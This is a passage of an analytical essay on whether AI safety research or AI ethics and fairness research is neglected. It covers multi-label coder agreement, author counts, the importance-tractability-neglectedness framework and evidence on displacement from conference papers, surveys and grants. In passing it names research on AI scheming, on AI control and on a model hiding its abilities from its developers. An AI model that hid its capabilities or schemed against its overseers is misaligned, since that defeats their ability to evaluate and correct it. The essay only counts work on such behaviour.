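Ordinary kappa doesn't work when a paper can have several labels. The simplest alternative is to treat each label as a separate yes-or-no question and pool the results, adding up observed minus chance agreement (Pₒ − Pₑ) for all the labels and dividing by the sum of 1 − Pₑ. If Pₒ and Pₑ are 95% and 80% for safety, and 90% and 70% for fairness, the pooled kappa is (0.15 + 0.20) / (0.20 + 0.30) = 0.70. Moons and Vandervieren extend this method to more than two coders.

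Counting people who work in two fields gives quite different results from counting papers. In Roytburg and Miller's data, only 9.5% of papers are mixed, but 51% of authors with at least two papers are. An author with one pure safety paper and one pure ethics paper counts as mixed, even though neither paper does. Among authors with a single paper, the mixed share is 9.1%, almost the same as for papers.

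The 51% might suggest that half of these researchers work across the divide, but chance alone would produce more. If papers received their labels at random in the same proportions, the mixed share among authors with exactly two papers would be

1 − 0.446² − 0.459² = 0.59

and it would be higher still for those with three or more. So the figure is better evidence that authors specialise. It would be more informative to give each author a fraction, so that someone with nine safety papers and one ethics paper counts as 0.9 of a safety researcher.

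### Signs of a fragile comparison, and what to report

A comparison is fragile if any of these is true:

- A single disputed block is larger than the gap between the fields.
- The lead changes hands when the count starts a year later or leaves out one type of conference.
- The coders disagree about more papers than the gap contains.
- One field includes a neighbouring subject, such as privacy or robustness, and the other has no equivalent.
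- The result reverses when shared papers count as halves.

A fragile comparison may still be correct, but it needs a more careful statement than "X is neglected compared with Y". At a minimum, anyone publishing such a comparison should report:

1. The definitions, sources, period and unit, and whether they chose them before seeing the results.
2. The size of every subdomain, so that readers can move the blocks themselves.
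3. The main ratio with the lowest and highest defensible ones, and the choice behind each.
4. The rule for work that belongs to two fields, and how much of it there is.
5. The coders' raw agreement and kappa for each decision, and how often each coder used each label.
6. A human check of a random sample, including items on which the coders agreed.

Silva already does most of this. For frontier safety and fairness, the result could read: "From 2020 to 2025, these ten conferences published 1.23 frontier safety papers for every fairness paper. The ratio falls to 1.00 if alignment training is excluded, 0.80 if interpretability is excluded and 0.58 if both are excluded."

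## Judging a claim that one field is neglected

Even a carefully reported ratio only measures how much research exists. A small share doesn't show that a field deserves more research, because some problems are minor and others are so hard that more work would achieve little.

Neglect is easier to judge in medicine, where research funding can be compared with deaths. According to Coefficient Giving's *Strategic Cause Selection*, cancer causes roughly eight times as many deaths as tuberculosis but gets about 100 times as much research funding, over $80 billion a year against $800 million. Tuberculosis gets about a twelfth as much money per death. If tuberculosis killed a hundredth as many people as cancer, the same $800 million would look fair. AI has no agreed measure equivalent to the number of deaths, because safety and ethics researchers disagree about which harms are likely and how bad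 they would be.

### Importance, tractability and neglectedness

The usual framework for such judgements began with the charity evaluator GiveWell, which set out in 2012 to choose causes more systematically. It thought donors asked too few critical questions about which causes to support. The project later became Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, which compares causes by their importance (how many individuals a problem affects, and how badly), tractability (whether more money would bring progress) and neglectedness (how little attention they get from donors, businesses and governments).

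Oehlsen (2024), in *Philanthropic Cause Prioritization*, describes the criteria as proxies for cost-effectiveness, for use when estimating it directly is too difficult or error-prone. A field's neglect therefore counts in its favor only as a sign that work on it may be cost-effective.

A formula in 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* makes the criteria more exact. 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice, breaks down the good that one more person would do like this:

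good done / extra person = (good done / % of problem solved) × (% of problem solved / % increase in effort) × (% increase in effort / extra person)

The first factor is importance. The second is tractability, which 80,000 Hours measures as the fraction of the problem that doubling the effort would solve. The third is neglectedness, which matters because one person adds 1% to a field of 100 people but only 0.1% to a field of 1,000.

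How quickly the value of extra people falls depends on the returns to effort. Owen Cotton-Barratt argues that in a field with many separate problems, benefits tend to grow with the logarithm of the resources invested, because people solve the cheapest problems first. Each doubling of effort then achieves about as much as the last. If V is the value of solving the whole problem, s is the fraction that a doubling would solve and R is the existing effort, then

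value of one more person ≈ V × s / (0.69 × R)

where 0.69 is the natural logarithm of 2. Suppose two problems are equally important, and a doubling of effort would solve 10% of either. If 100 people work on the first, one more would solve about 0.14% of it. If 400 people work on the second, one more would solve only 0.036%. Someone who finds 100 people where there are really 400 will therefore overrate the value of an extra person by a factor of four.

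An error of that size is easy to make. Silva counted 2,182 papers on frontier safety but only 567 on alignment in the narrow sense. Using the larger number as R when the concern is alignment makes extra alignment research look just over a quarter as valuable as it is.

Widening both V and R would avoid this particular mistake. 80,000 Hours advises assessing scale and neglectedness together, for the same problem, and warns that narrow problems tend to score better than broad ones. Malaria, for example, looks more pressing than global health because it is a particularly promising part of it. For the same reason, it would be unfair to compare "scheming by AI systems" with "fairness", or "racial bias in hiring software" with "AI safety".

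80,000 Hours also scores problems on a logarithmic scale, where two points mean a factor of ten. A fourfold difference in effort is only 1.2 points, and the organisation treats total differences of three points or less as close calls. Redrawing the categories can change which of two fields appears to receive more effort, but a gap of this size would rarely be enough to choose between them, and a large difference in importance would outweigh it.

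Under the same model, if returns are logarithmic and total effort is fixed, the best division gives each field effort in proportion to its V × s. A field with 2% of the total V × s should get 2% of the effort. Anyone who thinks 2% is too low has to argue that the field is more important or more tractable than its V × s implies, which counting papers can't show.

### Weaknesses of the framework

The evidence for logarithmic returns is mostly indirect. Cotton-Barratt cites the philosopher Nicholas Rescher, who observed in 1978 that first-rate scientific discoveries came at a steady rate while resources grew exponentially. Approvals of new drugs in the United States have followed a similar pattern, although Cotton-Barratt acknowledges that this may not be only because easy discoveries are running out.

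The rule is also less reliable for very new fields. A study that Cotton-Barratt mentions compared the number of leading contributors with the total number of contributors, and found a logarithmic relation in mature fields but a square-root relation in young ones. If benefits grow with the square root of effort, a count that is wrong by a factor of four makes the answer wrong by only a factor of two. The square-root relation may fit frontier safety better, since 59% of Silva's safety papers from 2020 to 2025 appeared in 2025 alone.

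The formula doesn't work at zero effort, because it gives infinite value to the first person working on a problem. 80,000 Hours avoids this by assuming that even an obscure problem gets at least $1 million a year unless a thorough search shows otherwise.

The essay *Against neglectedness* raises a different objection, that partly solving some problems brings almost no benefit. It suggests AI alignment as a possible example, since a nearly aligned superintelligence might still be a disaster. Every necessary hour of work would then be worth the same, however many people had already worked on the problem.

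Cotton-Barratt argues that the expected benefits of work on a single problem of unknown difficulty are often logarithmic too. If a solution is as likely to need between 100 and 200 years of work as between 200 and 400, the second hundred years adds as much to the chance of success as the next two hundred. The objection would be right if people knew how much work the solution needed, but they don't, so it weakens the case for neglectedness less than it first seems to.

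The essay argues more convincingly that returns should fall more slowly in a large field, because it has more easy problems to use up. A thousand people might crowd a small field but not a large one. The essay also criticizes the framework for overlooking how well a person suits a field. 80,000 Hours replied that it scores personal fit separately and lets it change the result by up to a factor of 100.

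A field can also be small for good reasons. If well-informed funders with sensible values have passed over a topic, that is some evidence that it isn't promising. 80,000 Hours says neglectedness is useful only where other people ignore a problem "for bad reasons", such as not caring about those it affects, and gives future generations as an example.

Silva could make the same argument about Black communities, and Coefficient Giving says that neglected causes often involve helping people who lack resources and influence. The argument supports both camps, so it can't be used to rank them. Over the last decade, Coefficient Giving has also put more weight on importance and less on tractability, which it found hard to predict. That may be sensible, but it makes the decision depend mostly on importance, the factor that safety and ethics researchers disagree about most.

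### What each side says

People who think safety is neglected often cite its share of research. ETO called safety research "a drop in the bucket" when it published the 2% figure. The news outlet Semafor had reported ETO's earlier count as a sign that there was more talk about safety than research. It gave shares of 5% for American papers and 1% for Chinese ones. It also noted that the definition included bias, and that the centre ETO belongs to had received over $100 million from Open Philanthropy, whose main backer is a prominent advocate of AI safety. The funding is relevant, but the broad definition probably raised safety's share, and a funder who wanted safety to look neglected would have chosen a narrower one.

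Others cite the few hundred technical researchers that McAleese counted. A reader of *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* called the total "puny" compared with the number of jobs related to climate change. Another objected that most green jobs aren't research. McAleese replied that the answer depends on the comparison, since the Apollo programme employed about 400,000 people while Newton worked out universal gravitation alone. His closer comparisons, which he got from ChatGPT, included about 3,000 researchers for the Human Genome Project and 2,000 for the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine. These examples suggest that a few thousand people can solve a hard technical problem, but the genome project had a well-defined goal, and nobody knows how much work alignment needs.

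On the other side, Lazar and Nelson wrote in *AI safety on whose terms?* (2023) that companies were reportedly investing heavily in AI safety "even as they cut 'trust and safety' teams" that dealt with harms from current systems. They wanted research on how AI affects society as well as on the technology, and thought the technical safety agenda was inadequate for future dangers too. By "even as", they claimed only that the investment and the cuts happened at the same time. Technology companies were cutting staff of many kinds then, so the trust and safety teams might have shrunk even without the investment in AI safety.

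Silva makes the stronger claim that safety has overshadowed ethics, and quotes two well-known figures on the safety side. Max Tegmark, co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, said that after extinction "all these other issues cease to even matter". Geoffrey Hinton called the prospect of AI surpassing and replacing people "a more serious threat to humanity than bias and discrimination".

Silva also draws on Émile Torres and Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist known for her work on racial bias in face analysis. Torres and Gebru trace much of the safety movement's thinking to eugenics and argue that its promises to benefit all of humanity leave out marginalised people. If they are right, that is a reason to distrust the movement's judgements about what is important. But neither the history nor the quotations show that anyone stopped working on discrimination as a result.

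An editorial in *Nature*, quoted in *Big bang, low bar*, told people to "[s]top talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". Tech Policy Press' *From Doomsday to Due Diligence* is more careful. It accepts that a focus on extinction has some value but calls it counterproductive when it crowds out other kinds of research, and whether that happens is an empirical question.

### Has safety displaced ethics?

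Displacement means that there is less ethics work than there would have been if safety work had not grown. Conference papers show little sign of it. The table gives Silva's counts at ten conferences and the shares calculated from them.

| Main subject | Papers in 2020 | Share | Papers in 2025 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier safety | 34 | 0.5% | 1,282 | 6.4% |
| AI ethics | 318 | 4.6% | 1,213 | 6.0% |
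| Everything else | 6,594 | 94.9% | 17,665 | 87.6% |

According to Silva, ethics' share stayed between 5% and 7% throughout, ending slightly higher than it began, and the number of ethics papers nearly quadrupled. The share that safety gained came from other machine-learning research. The conferences also accepted almost three times as many papers in 2025 as in 2020, so safety papers could increase without displacing ethics papers.

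Ethics looks most neglected in the 2025 figures for the seven main machine-learning and language conferences, where its share was 4.2%, compared with 6.4% for safety. Silva presents this as a fall, but ethics averaged about 4.1% there from 2020 to 2024 and was probably at about 3% in 2020, so its share must have risen and then dropped back. The drop could be an early sign of displacement or ordinary variation between years.

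Research on race shows a similar pattern, with far fewer papers. Papers with a substantial focus on race rose from 17 to 69, slightly faster than accepted papers in general. Silva expected this research to stay out of the conferences where safety grew, and the four machine-learning conferences published only 30 such papers in six years. But race research was already scarce there before safety became a large subject.

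None of these figures can show what would have happened if safety research had not grown. ChatGPT made many people worry about AI, and some who went into safety research might otherwise have studied discrimination. A better test would be to follow people who wrote ethics papers before 2023 and see how many moved to safety, and whether newcomers replaced them.

#### Public concern

Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested a different kind of displacement in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three survey experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five headlines with short texts about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Others read about immediate harms or about benefits, and a control group read nothing. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes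 were, and how large their impact would be.

The existential headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but didn't consistently lower concern about immediate harms. In the first study, people who read them also rated AI as more capable of causing immediate harm.

An exception came in the second study, where the existential headlines lowered the expected impact of immediate harms by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale. That drop just missed statistical significance after correction for the number of tests. The larger third study estimated a rise of 0.11 points. Its margin of error rules out a fall of more than about 0.2 points, but the conflict between the two studies leaves some doubt.

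The essay *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* goes too far when it cites the experiments as proof that existential risk doesn't distract from immediate harms. Hoes and Gilardi asked members of the public for their opinions just after showing them a few headlines. Someone rating two dangers doesn't have to choose between them, but a foundation with a fixed budget has to choose between grants. Years of news coverage might also have effects that five headlines don't.

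#### Money and policy

The available funding evidence covers only a few grants, but it doesn't show a decline. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against bias in AI, $570,000 over five years. In August 2023, after months of publicity about AI and extinction, Ford gave the group $1.33 million over three years. Ford's support for the Distributed AI Research Institute, which Gebru founded, rose from $1 million over three years to $1.1 million over two. But foundations plan grants well in advance, so any harm to fundraising might have appeared later.

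Whether safety funding displaces fairness work also depends on where the money would have gone otherwise. A foundation that chose AI safety because it cares about global catastrophes would probably have spent the money on something like pandemic prevention if it had stayed out of AI. Displacement is more likely inside a company or government department, where one manager may have to divide a fixed number of posts between work on fairness and work on dangerous capabilities.

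Government actions support both sides. At Britain's AI Safety Summit in 2023, three of the four discussions of risk dealt with catastrophe and only one with harms such as unfairness. President Biden's executive order that autumn covered bias, privacy and lost jobs as well as dangerous capabilities. Britain's AI institute later excluded bias from its work, which is the clearest case of a public body narrowing its scope, but its stated reason was security. Silva mentions political attacks on diversity programmes. In the United States, these may have hurt research on discrimination more than competition from safety research did.

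### Small topics inside growing fields

A field can grow quickly while some of its topics still have few papers. The 28 papers that Silva found on scheming, dangerous capabilities, AI control and biological risk make up 1.3% of safety research, although such dangers are a large part of the public case for that research. Interpretability, red-teaming and alignment training account for 72%. A funder who saw only that safety research had grown 38-fold might conclude that AI control no longer needed funding.

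The 28 papers probably make these topics look more neglected than they are, because much of the work never reaches a conference. McAleese's evaluations category includes 31 full-time equivalents at METR, 19 at Apollo Research and the 50 at Britain's AI Security Institute. Much of these organisations' work is testing for dangerous capabilities and deception. Some papers filed under interpretability or red-teaming could also help detect scheming.

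Seventy-seven ethics papers name Black or African-diaspora communities. They make up 1.8% of ethics papers and 0.1% of all papers, and only five appeared at machine-learning conferences. Among the 254 papers that focus on race, 137 refer only to "racial or ethnic minorities". The count of 77 is a minimum, because Silva read only abstracts and a human check found papers that the count had missed, such as those that mention "dark-skinned patients". Even twice that number would be a small share of the more than 4,000 ethics papers.

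Silva counted one paper on biological risk and 77 on harm to Black communities, but we can't conclude from this that biological risk is more neglected. Biological risk is a narrow technical subject, while harm to Black communities covers work on stereotypes, medicine, policing and many other things, and the harms differ in size and likelihood. The counts do show that a total for safety or ethics is useless to someone who cares about either topic.

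A falling share can also mislead. Theoretical work on agent foundations fell from 17.6% of safety papers in 2020 to 0.6% in 2025, even though the number of papers rose from about six to about eight. Researchers were still working on the subject, but almost none of the field's growth went to it.

A field may also be short of a particular kind of person. AI safety fellowships will probably graduate more than 2,000 people in 2026, while organisations struggle to find senior researchers to supervise them. An experienced supervisor could help far more than another beginner, even though each would add one person to the count.

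### When work in one field helps the other

Research on one problem sometimes helps with another. 80,000 Hours gives the example of ageing: few people study how to prevent it directly, but most progress probably comes from the much larger amount of general biomedical research. Its usual advice is to count only direct effort and then lower the tractability score, because other researchers will already have tried many of the promising ideas. Alternatively, one can add the indirect work at a discount:

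effective effort = direct effort + w × neighbouring effort

where w is the usefulness of the neighbouring work compared with direct work. If w is the same in both directions, spillovers bring the fields closer together. With Silva's 567 alignment papers and 1,778 fairness papers, the ratio is 0.32 if w is 0. It rises to 0.41 if w is 0.1 and to 0.71 if w is 0.5. Nobody has measured w, and it must vary a great deal between projects.

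Some work in one field does help the other. Both study opaque models, for instance, so a better way to inspect those models could help both. One of the few safety papers in Silva's count with a substantial focus on race presents an interpretability method for image generators and uses it to analyse bias. In the other direction, a paper from an ethics conference draws lessons for AI safety from the history of community work on road safety.

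But w can also be negative. Some toxicity filters harm speakers of African American English, so counting every toxicity filter as incidental help for fairness would record some of that harm as progress.

People who want directed effort can also fairly reply that researchers in a neighbouring field tend to help only with the problems that interest them. Only 11% of safety papers, and 2% of interpretability papers, mention harm to people or social groups. About 1% use data from participants. A tool for inspecting models may show that a hiring system responds to race, but someone still has to find out which applicants lost jobs and what would compensate them. Likewise, an audit of that system won't show whether a more advanced model is hiding its abilities from its developers.

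Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh warn that problems that fall between the fields can be neglected when each community expects the other to deal with them. They suggest choosing shared problems and working on them together, which is more reliable than hoping for useful side effects.

### "Only 2% of AI research is about safety"

This is roughly right as a description of ETO's count of English-language articles from 2018 to 2023, and the later data imply about 3%. Because ETO's definition is broad, the figure isn't an estimate of work on catastrophic risk.

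A 2% share is too small only if safety accounts for more than 2% of the importance and tractability of all AI research. Many people would accept that it does, since the category covers most ways AI systems go wrong, but they would be relying on their beliefs about AI and would probably say the same if the figure were 4%. Anyone claiming neglect would also have to show that more researchers could make useful progress, and that work outside the category, such as ordinary product testing, wasn't already meeting the need.

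The evidence supports the narrower claim that about 2% of English-language AI articles from 2018 to 2023 dealt with safety in a broad sense that includes bias. An argument for more work on scheming, for example, should start from the number of people who study scheming.

### "Bias gets more attention than alignment"

A claim that one field is neglected could be about research or about public attention. For research papers, the claim that alignment is neglected relative to fairness holds under one reasonable set of definitions. From 2020 to 2025, the ten conferences in Silva's count published about three fairness papers for every paper on alignment, narrowly defined.

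The gap had probably shrunk by 2025. If alignment papers followed the same pattern as safety papers in general, about 330 of the 567 appeared that year, compared with about 485 on fairness. Adding interpretability to alignment would give about 750 papers and reverse the order. Anyone making the claim therefore needs to specify the period and whether interpretability counts as alignment.

Fairness research has no comparable headcount or spending total, so nobody can say whether the claim is true of people or money. The opposite is quite likely at the largest AI companies, given their published research and the changes to their ethics teams. Public concern fits the claim better. Hoes and Gilardi's participants thought immediate harms more likely than existential ones, though the immediate harms included misinformation and job losses as well as bias.

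Even if bias does get more attention, alignment may not be neglected. A threefold difference in effort counts for only one point on 80,000 Hours' scale, so anyone making the claim also needs a view about how important each problem is. Someone who thinks misaligned AI could kill everyone will conclude that alignment needs more people even if the two fields are the same size, and even a ratio of ten to one won't persuade someone who thinks that risk is negligible.

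### "Safety has crowded out ethics"

The claim that safety research has crowded out ethics research assumes that there is less ethics work than there would otherwise have been, and that the growth of safety is the reason. The conference data don't support the first assumption. Ethics papers nearly quadrupled, and their share of all papers was higher in 2025 than in 2020. Safety narrowly overtook ethics in 2025, but that doesn't mean ethics research shrank.

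The claim might still be true in particular places. A company may have moved jobs from fairness to frontier safety, or a government may have used its only available meeting to discuss extinction. Showing this would require budgets or staff records from before and after the decision, and some evidence of what the decision-makers would have done otherwise. Lazar and Nelson's observation about trust and safety teams is a good reason to look for such records.

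Until someone estimates how large ethics research would have been without safety research, critics of AI safety would do better to say that the field has grown much faster than ethics at the main conferences while paying almost no attention to race. Silva's data support that criticism without such an estimate.
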